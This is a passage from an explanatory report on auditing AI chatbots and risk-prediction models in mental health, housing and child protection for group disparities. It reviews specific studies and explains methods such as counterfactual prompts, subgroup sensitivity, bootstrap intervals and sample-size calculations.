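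### When raters disagree

The two psychologists' ratings of empathy agreed only moderately at best. A larger test suggests this is normal. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and didn't know which model had written which reply. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters.

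The raters disagreed most about whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on this scale, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are defensible, but averaging the two psychiatrists' scores gives a rating that reflects neither standard.

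Differences in strictness between psychiatrists needn't bias a fairness audit. If every psychiatrist rates both versions of a reply, a strict one will be strict with both, and the difference between groups will remain. But if the strict psychiatrist rated mainly replies to Black clients and the lenient one mainly replies to White clients, the audit would find a large racial gap even if the replies were identical, because their average ratings differed by 1.69 points on the scale for the chatbot's limits.

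Auditors also have to say which end of a scale is good. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treat one psychiatrist's high scores for harm as a sign of more harmful replies.

Lay people can also rate replies. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 participants read replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment and rated GPT-4o's replies higher on empathic listening than those of mental health professionals. The largest difference was in how much the replies pointed to something the person could do. Lay raters are better placed to judge whether a reply would make them feel understood than whether its advice is safe.

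An auditor can easily hide the model's name from raters, but hiding the client's identity is much harder because the reply may mention it. For ratings of warmth, the auditor can delete these mentions from both the request and the reply. This doesn't work for ratings of stereotyping, because the rater has to judge those mentions.

### Later models

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a November audit of six models, found very little difference in how safely the models treated different groups. The researchers took 1,307 posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other distress and made several versions of each. Most versions opened with a sentence giving the writer one of nine marginalised identities, such as trans, Muslim or disabled, or one of four majority identities, such as White or straight. As controls, some versions opened with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher",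 and one had no added sentence.

On posts about suicide and self-harm, the rates at which models recognised the risk and offered crisis support differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The differences between models were much larger. Phi-4-mini recognised suicide risk in about half of its replies, and Gemini-3.8-Flash did so in at least 96%.

Goel and colleagues suggest that earlier disparities may have shrunk as models improved. Their results can't show this, because GPT-4 also showed little difference in the 2024 audit when the auditors only added a cue to the same post. A fair comparison would repeat that audit's other test, which used posts by different people.

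The explanation for the distress did change. One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent. When the post began "I'm White", the model's reply mentioned "financial worries", but when it began "I'm an immigrant", the same sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead. On the self-harm posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7% of replies to marginalised writers and 0.3% of replies to majority ones. For immigrants, the rate was 34%. Phi-4-mini almost never did this, and the rate for marginalised writers across all six models was 3.6%.

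With about 250,000 replies to rate, the team used another model, GPT-5-nano, as the judge. A judge may share the bias it is meant to detect. For example, if it also associates immigrants with trouble over immigration, it may not flag a reply that assumes such trouble when the writer never mentioned any. One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions, confirming 24 of 25 flagged replies and finding no problems in 25 unflagged ones. The first result is reassuring, but the second is weak evidence about missed cases. A judge that missed a problem in one unflagged reply in ten, well above the rate of problems this judge reported, would still pass that check about 7% of the time. An auditor can also test the judge by showing it the same reply with a different identity in the request.

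### Stigma towards a diagnosis

A chatbot may also treat people differently because of their mental health condition. In the Stanford-led study *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) adapted a survey used to measure stigma among the American public. They wrote 72 vignettes about people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, varying each person's race, gender and education. Five models answered 14 multiple-choice questions about each vignette, including whether they would work closely with the person and whether the person was likely to be violent. The prompt included a summary of good therapeutic practice to give the models the best chance of doing well.

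GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time. For alcohol dependence, the rates were 43% and 79%. Four of the five models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none showed any towards people with daily troubles. Larger models didn't consistently show less stigma.

A language model has no family, so its answer to the survey question about someone marrying into the family is at most a clue to how it might treat a client. Moore and colleagues accept that survey answers may not match behaviour. Their second experiment tested behaviour more directly by giving models ten messages that a client might send, such as one from a person who believes they are dead, and checking whether the replies were clinically appropriate. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall,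 compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Replies to messages suggesting mania were almost always appropriate, but GPT-4o replied appropriately to messages suggesting delusions only about 45% of the time. A service that reported only the overall average would hide how badly the model served people with delusions.

*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the therapy company BetterHelp, extended the survey to eight newer models and four more conditions. It also examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and found much more stigma there than in the answers. One model accepted a person with depression because the condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to reject someone.

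Some of the increase depends on a broad definition of stigma. Sankar and colleagues counted the words "shows signs of an eating disorder" as stigma when used about a vignette they had written to depict an eating disorder, because they reasoned that wellness culture could explain the behaviour. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the models tested. On the daily troubles vignettes, it found 18 stigmatising statements in its own reasoning and between 40 and 58 in that of the three other models they compared most closely. Opus may have reasoned better, or it may have rated its own phrasing leniently. The judge's close overall agreement with human annotators doesn't settle which explanation is right.

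### Advice for clinicians, caregivers and patients

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined how advice changes depending on who is asking. They wrote 19 cases, each in three versions: a clinician's terse notes on a patient, a caregiver's description of a relative, and a patient's own message with typing errors. They paired each version with five questions, one open and four about particular kinds of treatment. They sent every combination to 41 models three times and collected 35,055 replies. They did not set correct answers because experts often disagree about treatment.

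The clearest example concerns lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often the models recommended it.

| Question | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

The models could evidently connect the patient's description with the drug, since they usually recommended it when the patient asked about medication. In a separate task, the researchers had 29 of the models rate treatments from −3 to +3. Twenty of them had never recommended the drug to patients who asked the open question, but rated it 2.2 on average for those same patients. Among replies that mentioned the drug, 70 of 240 to clinicians included a dose, compared with 4 of 265 to caregivers and patients.

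Part of the gap may come from the wording. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that described a condition, while the caregiver's named it in six and the patient's in seven. Outside an experiment, patients and caregivers also tend to name a diagnosis less often than clinicians do, because someone without a clinician often has no diagnosis.

The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients and 66% of replies to clinicians. That advice is sensible, but it may be of little use to someone who can't afford an appointment or faces a long wait. They could get much of the missing information by asking about medication, but only if they knew that a drug might be an option. People who already know something about treatment therefore get more from the same chatbot.

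Lisdexamfetamine calls for caution because it carries significant risks for people with anorexia, bulimia or bipolar disorder, and a patient may have one of these without knowing it. The models rated the drug below zero for all three. A reply could still say that an approved medication exists and that a prescriber would need to rule out other conditions first. The audit tested the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to consumer chatbots, so users may see different advice.

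### Gender identity, autism, culture and language

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3 on 50 real questions to therapists, adding a statement that the writer was straight, or that they were gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. The researchers submitted each version three times. The replies were about equally complete and supportive, but those to LGBTQIA+ writers contained more unsupported assumptions and occasional stereotypes. The researchers grouped all the LGBTQIA+ identities together, so the result doesn't show how transgender people fared. In Goel and colleagues' audit, up to 15% of Qwen3.5-9B's replies attributed distress to being trans.

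In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether specific stereotypes of autistic people influence a model's advice. They listed 12 common stereotypes and wrote dilemmas to match, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. They first confirmed that the advice changed when the imagined user claimed the stereotyped trait, such as being introverted, or its opposite. Then they had the user say only that they were autistic. If the advice shifted in the same direction as it had for a user who claimed to be introverted, the model was treating autism as if it meant introversion.

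Across 345,000 replies from six models, this happened most consistently for the stereotypes that autistic people are introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. The models more often advised autistic users to avoid social events, confrontation, new experiences and dating. Some of the 11 autistic people interviewed found such advice affirming, while others called it infantilising and worried that it would isolate vulnerable people.

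Culture is harder to test because it affects how people describe distress as well as what helps them. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gives models the same emotional experience and varies the user's age, gender and culture. In its example, the reply to a woman from a Confucian culture refers to her culture, while the reply to a man from an English-speaking culture focuses on solving the problem. People from those cultures would have to judge whether either user would want that reply.

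Language poses similar difficulties. Flathers and colleagues wrote their cases in American English and name other languages, including Indigenous ones, as a priority for later rounds. Adding a label isn't enough to test a dialect, because the test also requires messages in people's own wording.

Affected people can contribute most by helping to write the test messages and the criteria for rating replies. An auditor could describe a situation, such as losing a job and no longer sleeping, and ask speakers of a dialect to write the message they would actually send. Clinicians who know the dialect could confirm that the messages are equally serious. The speakers could then say what would make a reply useful, insulting or impossible to act on, and the auditor could turn their answers into rating criteria before seeing any results. Wohn and colleagues took their stereotypes from published research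 and interviewed autistic people to help interpret the findings. Involving autistic people earlier might have changed which dilemmas the study tested. Judging by the interviews, they would still have disagreed with one another, so an audit should report how raters' views divided as well as the average.

### Telling adaptation from stereotype

All these tests check for differences between replies, but identical replies aren't always the goal. A helpline for trans people may help a trans teenager more than a general one would, and discrimination does contribute to distress. A model that ignored identity completely would give some users worse help, even though it would pass a strict counterfactual test.

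One way to tell the difference is to check whether the reply sticks to what the client wrote. For example, a client might write that they are an immigrant and can't sleep because they are behind on rent.

| Reply | What the auditor would record |
|---|---|
| "Being behind on the rent would keep anyone awake." | Deals with the problem and leaves identity out |
| "That sounds exhausting. Does your immigration status affect what help you can get with the rent?" | Adaptation: deals with the problem and asks about identity |
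| "Living with the stress of your immigration status must be exhausting." | Stereotype: replaces the client's explanation with an assumption |

The last reply might be right. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation without support in the post may still be true, and that a client could find it perceptive. By asking a question, the chatbot can raise the possibility without assuming it's true, though people may tire of being asked about their identity every time they mention it.

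An auditor can also check whether a model offers identity-specific help to the groups whose identity it treats as a problem. In Goel and colleagues' audit, immigrants were the most likely to have their distress blamed on their identity, but fewer than 3% of replies to them suggested a service for immigrants. LGBTQ+ writers received a specific resource in 15% to 28% of replies. Part of this gap may reflect which helplines exist and are well known, but the replies to immigrants are hard to describe as adapted to their needs.

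Instructions can reduce the stereotyping. When Goel and colleagues gave the models guidelines developed with a clinician, the rate of blaming distress on a marginalised identity fell to 0.3% on the main set of posts about suicidal thoughts and 0.8% on the self-harm posts. But the models also mentioned identity less in general, so some useful references probably disappeared too. In contrast, the prompt that told GPT-4 to take identity into account could narrow a gap in empathy but encourage assumptions about the client. An audit that measures only stereotyping, or only the failure to consider identity, will favour instructions that reduce that problem even if they worsen the other.

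## Comparing errors between groups using recorded outcomes

A risk score, unlike a chatbot's reply, makes a prediction that can be checked against later events. An auditor can take past clients, work out what the tool would have predicted for each of them, and count its mistakes in each group. The method uses real clients and needs no raters. However, any gaps in the service's records carry over into the results, and most services have too few clients in their smaller groups for this method.

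### Decisions to make before seeing the results

The auditor first sets the outcome and a time limit, such as a recorded suicide attempt within 90 days of a visit. The threshold should be the score at which the service would act. The auditor then runs the model on clients whose records the developer didn't use for training. The auditor should separate training and test records by person, not by visit, because a model usually looks better than it is when the test includes people from its training data.

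The next step is to calculate sensitivity and the false positive rate for each group. An audit can only find gaps between the groups it compares, so one that covers only race and sex would miss gaps between insured and uninsured people, for example. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method tested on synthetic patient records, covers 12 social factors, such as insurance, income and housing, alongside race, sex and age.

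*KAISEN* also names three combinations of groups in advance. Combinations matter because opposite gaps can cancel out. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women are in need, and a tool has these sensitivities:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clients | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| White clients | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| All clients | 80% | 80% | 80% |

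The tool misses three times as many Black women as Black men. An audit by race alone or by sex alone finds no gap, so the disparity appears only in separate figures for the four combinations of race and sex.

Each gap also needs an uncertainty interval, which auditors often calculate with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. After about a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

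Finally, the auditor decides how large a gap calls for action and when a group has too few people to judge. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) marked a group's result "unreliable" if the group had fewer than 20 people with the outcome or fewer than 20 without it, or if the estimate's interval was wider than 0.12. A service in a hurry may treat an "unreliable" result as a pass, but it does not show that the group's result is acceptable.

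Few researchers set a standard for the tool itself. The review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends setting a minimum performance level for every group and not deploying the tool for any group where it performs below that level. None of the studies it reviewed had set one in advance. Without one, auditors may be tempted to decide that a gap between groups is acceptable after they have seen it.

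### Predicting housing for 471 homeless clients

The housing audit that Lee and colleagues published in April 2026 illustrates the method and shows how little can be concluded from a small test. A nonprofit's outreach workers had seen 471 homeless people at least monthly between 2019 and 2021. The models predicted the best housing each person reached by 2021: the streets, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

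The researchers turned each client's record into a written description and gave it to Llama models of two sizes. In some versions, they added an LLM's summary of the outreach workers' case notes. They tested both models without further training, and also fine-tuned the larger one by training it on clients whose outcomes were known.

With four outcomes instead of two, each group has four sensitivities. For outcome *c* and group *g*, the audit measures how far the group's sensitivity is from everyone's:

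Sensitivity gap(c, g) = | P(predicted c | actual c, group g) − P(predicted c | actual c) |

The version for statistical parity leaves out the actual outcome:

Parity gap(c, g) = | P(predicted c | group g) − P(predicted c) |

Lee and colleagues then take the mean and the maximum of these gaps across the outcomes.

Because the formulas compare a group with everyone, they understate the difference between two groups. Suppose women are a fifth of the clients with a given outcome, and their sensitivity is 0.209 below the overall figure. Men's sensitivity must then be 0.052 above it, so the difference between women and men is 0.261.

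| Model | Accuracy | Mean sensitivity gap | Largest sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Llama, no fine-tuning | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Random forest (a standard statistical model) | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Larger Llama, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Fine-tuned, with case-note summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries and past placement stressed | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |

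The model in the first row has the smallest mean gap but is useless, since random guessing among four outcomes would be right 25% of the time. A model that predicted "shelter" for everyone would have no gap. Gaps therefore mean little without the model's accuracy.

Fine-tuning made the model far more accurate but widened the gaps. Lee and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to the sample, which had about four men for every woman. Most of the models had lower sensitivity for women. Adding summaries cut the largest gap by more than half but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. In the last row, the prompt also included an instruction to pay attention to the best housing each client had reached before 2019, the strongest single predictor. Accuracy stayed at 68.6%, but the largest gap rose to 0.470. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model how much weight to give each piece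 of information, and that the prompt disrupted this weighting.

The test set is too small to support that explanation, though it is plausible. The set held 15% of the clients, or about 71 people. With four men for every woman, about 14 were women, or three or four for each outcome. Classifying one woman differently would change the women's sensitivity for that outcome by 25 to 33 points. If a model correctly identifies two out of four, the 95% interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 15% to 85%. A gap of 0.470 could arise if the model identified 47% of all the clients with some outcome but missed the only two women among them. The summaries lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which is about one person.

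Lee and colleagues give no intervals, and their tables don't identify the group or outcome behind each largest gap. They tried dividing the data in other ways and oversampling women, but neither led to consistent improvement. Cross-validation would have used the data better. It involves training the model several times, holding out different clients each time, until every client has been in a test set once. That would have tested predictions for about 94 women instead of 14, but it takes more computation because each round requires fine-tuning a large model again.

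### Three kinds of language tool on child-protection notes

Sample size was much less of a problem for Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*. They had 3,105,071 contact notes that child-protection workers in one US county wrote between about 2010 and 2020. They tested tools for predicting risk, finding people's names, and linking different mentions of the same person or thing.

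The county already used a score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The score estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. Field and colleagues rebuilt it with and without words from earlier notes about the child, and counted the 25% of cases with the highest scores as flagged, to match the county's threshold for mandatory investigation.

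| Black rate minus white rate, in percentage points | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, all 14,417 test cases | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Missed removals, all test cases | −2.9 | −4.0 |
| False positives, the 4,133 cases that had notes | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Missed removals, the cases that had notes | −0.9 | −4.4 |

The researchers conclude that adding notes does little, on the evidence, to worsen racial bias. The first row supports this, but among the children who had notes, the false positive rate rose from 32% to 40% and the gap between Black and white children more than doubled. These are the families whose scores the text could change directly, so the conclusion seems too generous. Field and colleagues do caution that results may differ in subsets of the data.

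When a court orders a child's removal, a worker could use a tool that finds names in text to search old notes for relatives who might take the child in. Four such tools all missed Black clients' names more often than white clients'. One popular tool, spaCy, found 61.5% of Black clients' first names in case notes and 72.8% of white clients'.

The most accurate tool found 97.2% of full names in one group and 98.9% in the other. These rates are close, but the tool missed names in the first group about two and a half times as often (2.8% versus 1.1%). The tools tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious". The test used people already in the county's records, but the tool would be most useful for finding relatives who aren't, so its error rates in practice could be higher or lower.

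The researchers had only 80 hand-marked test notes for the linking task. The version trained on the county's notes found more of the problems in notes about mostly Black families (83.6% against 81.6%) and more of the treatments and supports in notes about mostly white families (86.1% against 83.9%). Field and colleagues warn that differences between the groups on this task were generally not statistically significant.

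Each task could harm families differently. An inflated risk score can lead to an investigation. If a tool misses a relative's name, a child can be placed with strangers when a grandmother was available. A tool that highlights one family's problems and another's supports can affect how a worker sees both families. Field and colleagues also describe harms that equal error rates wouldn't remove. The model with notes gave higher scores to children who had notes, whether or not a removal followed, so it could lead to repeated investigation of families the agency already knows. Those families usually can't see or challenge the notes.

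### Suicide-risk models by race and ethnicity

In 2021, Coley and colleagues published the best-known mental health audit of this kind in *JAMA Psychiatry*. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes it as probably the first to test the latest suicide-risk methods by racial and ethnic group. The team used data from nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits at seven US health systems. They trained two models on half of the patients to predict death by suicide within 90 days of a visit, then tested them on the other half.

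The table shows sensitivity when the models flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Patients | Visits followed by suicide (training and test data) | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 62.2% (59.2–65.0) | 52.8% (50.0–55.8) |
| No race or ethnicity recorded | 313 | 27.5% (21.0–34.7) | 29.3% (22.8–36.5) |
| Black | 65 | 10.0% (0–23.0) | 6.7% (0–16.7) |

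The models also did well for Hispanic and Asian patients, and poorly for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. At a stricter cut-off, which flagged only the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, they identified nearly half of the suicides among white patients and about 7% of those among Black and American Indian patients, according to Kaiser Permanente.

Base rates probably explain part of this. The suicide rate was 0.56 per 10,000 visits for Black patients and 2.65 for white patients, so a model with a single cut-off will tend to flag fewer Black patients. But the models were also worse at ranking patients by risk within the disadvantaged groups, which a low rate alone doesn't explain. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 0.828 for white patients, where 0.5 is chance. Coley told The Hospitalist that such models rely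 on the assumption that past care reflects actual need, which is often false for people who have had trouble getting care.

A separate cut-off for each group could raise sensitivity. NEI, which trains clinicians in psychopharmacology, warns in its summary of the study that this may expose people at low risk to intrusive interventions. The test data support this warning, since only about 32 of about 580,000 visits by Black patients preceded a suicide. A model that flagged a tenth of these visits, including every visit that preceded a suicide, would still flag about 1,800 visits for each one that did.

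Later evaluations have had mixed results. Healio (2023) reports that Papini and colleagues' model for predicting suicide attempts performed well across races and ethnicities. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients With Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026) found comparable error rates for Black and white patients who had received opioids. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025), the larger disparity was between men and women. The patients were 92% male. A simpler model had an AUC of 0.566 for men and 0.494 (no better than chance) for women. A newer model raised these to 0.616 and 0.556.

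Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk estimation*, found no bias by age, sex or race in Maryland records. But they compared white patients with everyone else, which could have masked poor results for Black patients. More strikingly, the models generally worked better for people with a psychiatric diagnosis, outpatient care or a recorded social need. On the study's measure of unequal error, where 0 means no gap, the best type of model stayed within 0.09 of zero for race. For psychiatric diagnosis, the gap reached 0.56 in the worst case across all models. Kitchen and colleagues suggest that missing clinical information, often due to limited access to care, may be partly responsible.

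### What rare outcomes do to small groups

Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, used 755,322 visits in one Massachusetts health system. Only 1,141 of those visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. By their count, the primary care test set included only one Black patient who attempted suicide, and the mental health test set included twelve.

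With only one Black patient who had the outcome, a model's sensitivity for Black patients is either 0% or 100%. Josselyn and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio between groups of at least 0.8 as acceptable, and found race ratios below 0.6 in three of their four comparisons. They describe this as unfair treatment of Black patients but note how few there were. The primary care results can't support any conclusion about Black patients. The study also divided its data by visit, so the same patient may have appeared in both the training and test data.

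An auditor can work out in advance how many people a comparison needs. If the true sensitivities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference when each group has about this many people with the outcome:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 80% from 70% requires an *n* of 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290. At the suicide rate Coley and colleagues found for Black patients, 290 outcomes would take more than five million visits, nine times as many as their test data held. Distinguishing 62% from 10% would take about ten people per group, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. Their study could therefore establish that a gap existed, but not how large it was.

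Even that calculation is optimistic, because it counts each visit as a separate person. In the Coley data, 3,143 visits came from 768 people who died, or about four visits each. If the ratio was the same for Black patients, their 65 visits came from about 16 people, half of them in the test data.

Pooling several years or health systems helps, and so does choosing a more common outcome, such as attempts instead of deaths. Another option is to study a population in which the group isn't a minority. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that the original test sample for one well-known suicide model had no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients. In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model their team had built with data from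 an Indian Health Service hospital, where 98% of the patients in the study were American Indian.

The model had an AUC of 0.83. When it flagged the top quarter of emergency visits, it caught 78% of those followed by an attempt or death within 90 days, compared with 18% for the hospital's screening questions. The intervals are wide (65% to 92% for the model) because only 102 of 26,896 visits had the outcome. An existing model from the Mental Health Research Network had already reached an AUC of 0.81 in this population, far above the 0.599 in Coley's study. The two results aren't directly comparable, since they involve different models, settings and outcomes, but they suggest that poor performance for American Indian patients isn't inevitable.

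### What the records leave out

The method counts an error only when the person's outcome was recorded. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are in need, and the service has recorded the need of 90 in group A and 60 in group B. The tool finds 80% of the recorded cases in both groups and 10% of the unrecorded ones. The audit would report a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, but the true figures are 73% for group A and 52% for group B.

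Even deaths can be misrecorded. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes research on death reports from 37 US states, which found that software identified suicides among Black people significantly better when it accounted for race-specific patterns in the reports. If officials record more Black suicides as deaths of undetermined intent, a model that correctly flagged those people will seem to have raised false alarms.

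A model's inputs can be incomplete too. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* cites an asthma model that performed worse for the poorest quarter of children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of these children, compared with 24% of better-off children. An audit can detect the resulting errors if the outcomes are complete, but it can't show how well the model would perform with full records.

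The service's own actions also change the outcomes. If staff contact everyone the tool flags and prevent 30 people from attempting suicide, those 30 count as false positives. A group that gets more effective help will then seem to have more false alarms. In child protection, the recorded outcome can be largely a staff decision. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) notes that a worker's opinion of risk may in some cases account for most of the variation in whether children are removed. A model that predicts removals accurately may therefore have learned the workers' opinions. Field and colleagues also had risk data only for reports that the county chose to investigate, so they couldn't count children it should have investigated but didn't.

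People who never reach a service aren't in its records. The housing audit included only people whom outreach workers saw every month, so it left out anyone who avoided them or moved away. A national survey can fill some of these gaps but has others. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* (Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on survey answers from 452,344 US adults, with the answers weighted so that small groups counted as much as large ones. Weighting can't make up for the absence of prisoners and homeless people who sleep outside shelters, because the survey excludes them.

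Identity data are often missing or wrong. In Coley's study, patients with no recorded race or ethnicity had the highest suicide rate, 5.71 per 10,000 visits, and the models missed most of those deaths. An auditor who dropped incomplete records would have removed the group at greatest risk. Josselyn and colleagues instead put patients of unknown race into an "other" group with Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients. Patients of unknown race made more than four-fifths of the visits in that group, so its results indicate very little about the other three groups.

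Errors in recorded group membership usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool's sensitivity is 80% for one group and 60% for another, and a fifth of the people recorded in each group belong to the other. The measured sensitivities would be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. In the child-protection data, workers recorded race as they perceived it, and race was unknown for 11% of clients. Perceived race is useful for studying how workers treat people, but it may not match how families describe themselves.

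### Whether to collect identity data for audits

A provider can't compare errors by race, disability or gender identity if it doesn't record them. Leaving an attribute out of the model doesn't prevent bias, since the cost-based risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was racially biased even though it didn't use race. The provider can collect the information for the audit and still keep it from the model and from the staff who make decisions.

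Clients have good reasons to be wary. Someone whose immigration status is uncertain, or a trans person who isn't out to their family, may not trust a service to keep the information private, and being asked about it at first contact could put them off seeking help. Removing names offers limited protection in small groups, where two or three details can identify a person. For this reason, Goklish and colleagues left out patient-level statistics based on fewer than five people. An agency could also use the data for something other than the audit, which is a particular worry in child protection.

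Auditors can guess people's identities from names or postcodes to avoid asking them, but this classifies people without their input, and wrong guesses make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Guessing might be adequate for a first check on a large dataset, but it won't work for disability or sexuality.

On balance, providers should usually ask clients for demographic information, provided that answering is optional and doesn't affect the service they get. Clients should describe themselves, and the provider should store the answers apart from the case file and let only the auditors link the two. People who decline should stay in the audit as a separate group, given what happened to patients of unrecorded race in the suicide data. The case for asking is weaker where the provider has too few clients to learn anything from the answers. A charity with 14 women in its test data would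 take on the privacy risk for almost no evidence, unless it could pool results with similar services.

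## Studies of a child-welfare screening tool in use

Comparing a score with recorded outcomes can reveal its errors, but measuring its effect on families requires studying the tool in use. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Oregon stopped using a similar tool because of worries about race. The Allegheny studies include two different findings on race that can both be true. One study found that the tool alone would have widened the gap between Black and white children, while another found that introducing it narrowed the gap.

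### From a hotline call to a removal

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county handles a report about a child. Someone such as a teacher, doctor or neighbour raises a concern, and state staff classify the report, called a referral. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the tool plays no part in those decisions. The county can choose which other referrals to investigate, most of which allege neglect. A call screener gathers information about the household, can look up its history in the county's linked records, and then runs the tool.

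For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records such as earlier referrals, time in jail or on juvenile probation, and, in some versions, contact with public mental health services. It then converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, each of which covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data.

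The screener doesn't see every child's score. A 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives these rules, which have changed several times:

| Highest score in the household | Children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Don't investigate |
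| Any other case | | The highest score | None |

A supervisor makes the final decision and can override either default. If the supervisor "screens in" the referral, an investigator visits the family and has 60 days to finish the investigation. The investigator, who never sees the score, may close the matter, arrange services or, in severe cases, ask a court to remove a child.

The tool uses removal, a decision by the agency and a court, as a proxy label for serious harm. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a second report could have causes other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal has some of the same weakness. One caseworker told researchers that the county's own involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children".

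### The tool alone and the tool with screeners

That caseworker was speaking to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The team wanted to know what would have happened if the tool alone had decided which referrals the county investigated. It took every neglect referral that screeners had been free to accept or reject between August 2016 and May 2018, about 47,700 records of Black and white children. It then applied the rule that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated, since the tool's display marked those scores as high risk at the time.

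| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Screeners with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

For 22.3% of all the Black children in the study and 17.6% of all the white children, the tool would have called for an investigation but the screeners decided against one. For another 13.1% of the Black children and 19.5% of the white children, the screeners chose an investigation when the tool would not have. (The paper prints 29.5% for the last figure, which doesn't fit its own totals.) Compared with following the tool alone, the screeners' choices lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about nine percentage points and raised it for white children by about two.

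In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. Many thought the tool overrated the risk to children in families with long public records and ignored the current allegation. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to reject the referral because they thought an investigation couldn't help a child who wasn't at home. In another case, a mother allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool put the family under the low-risk protocol, and the screener decided to override it.

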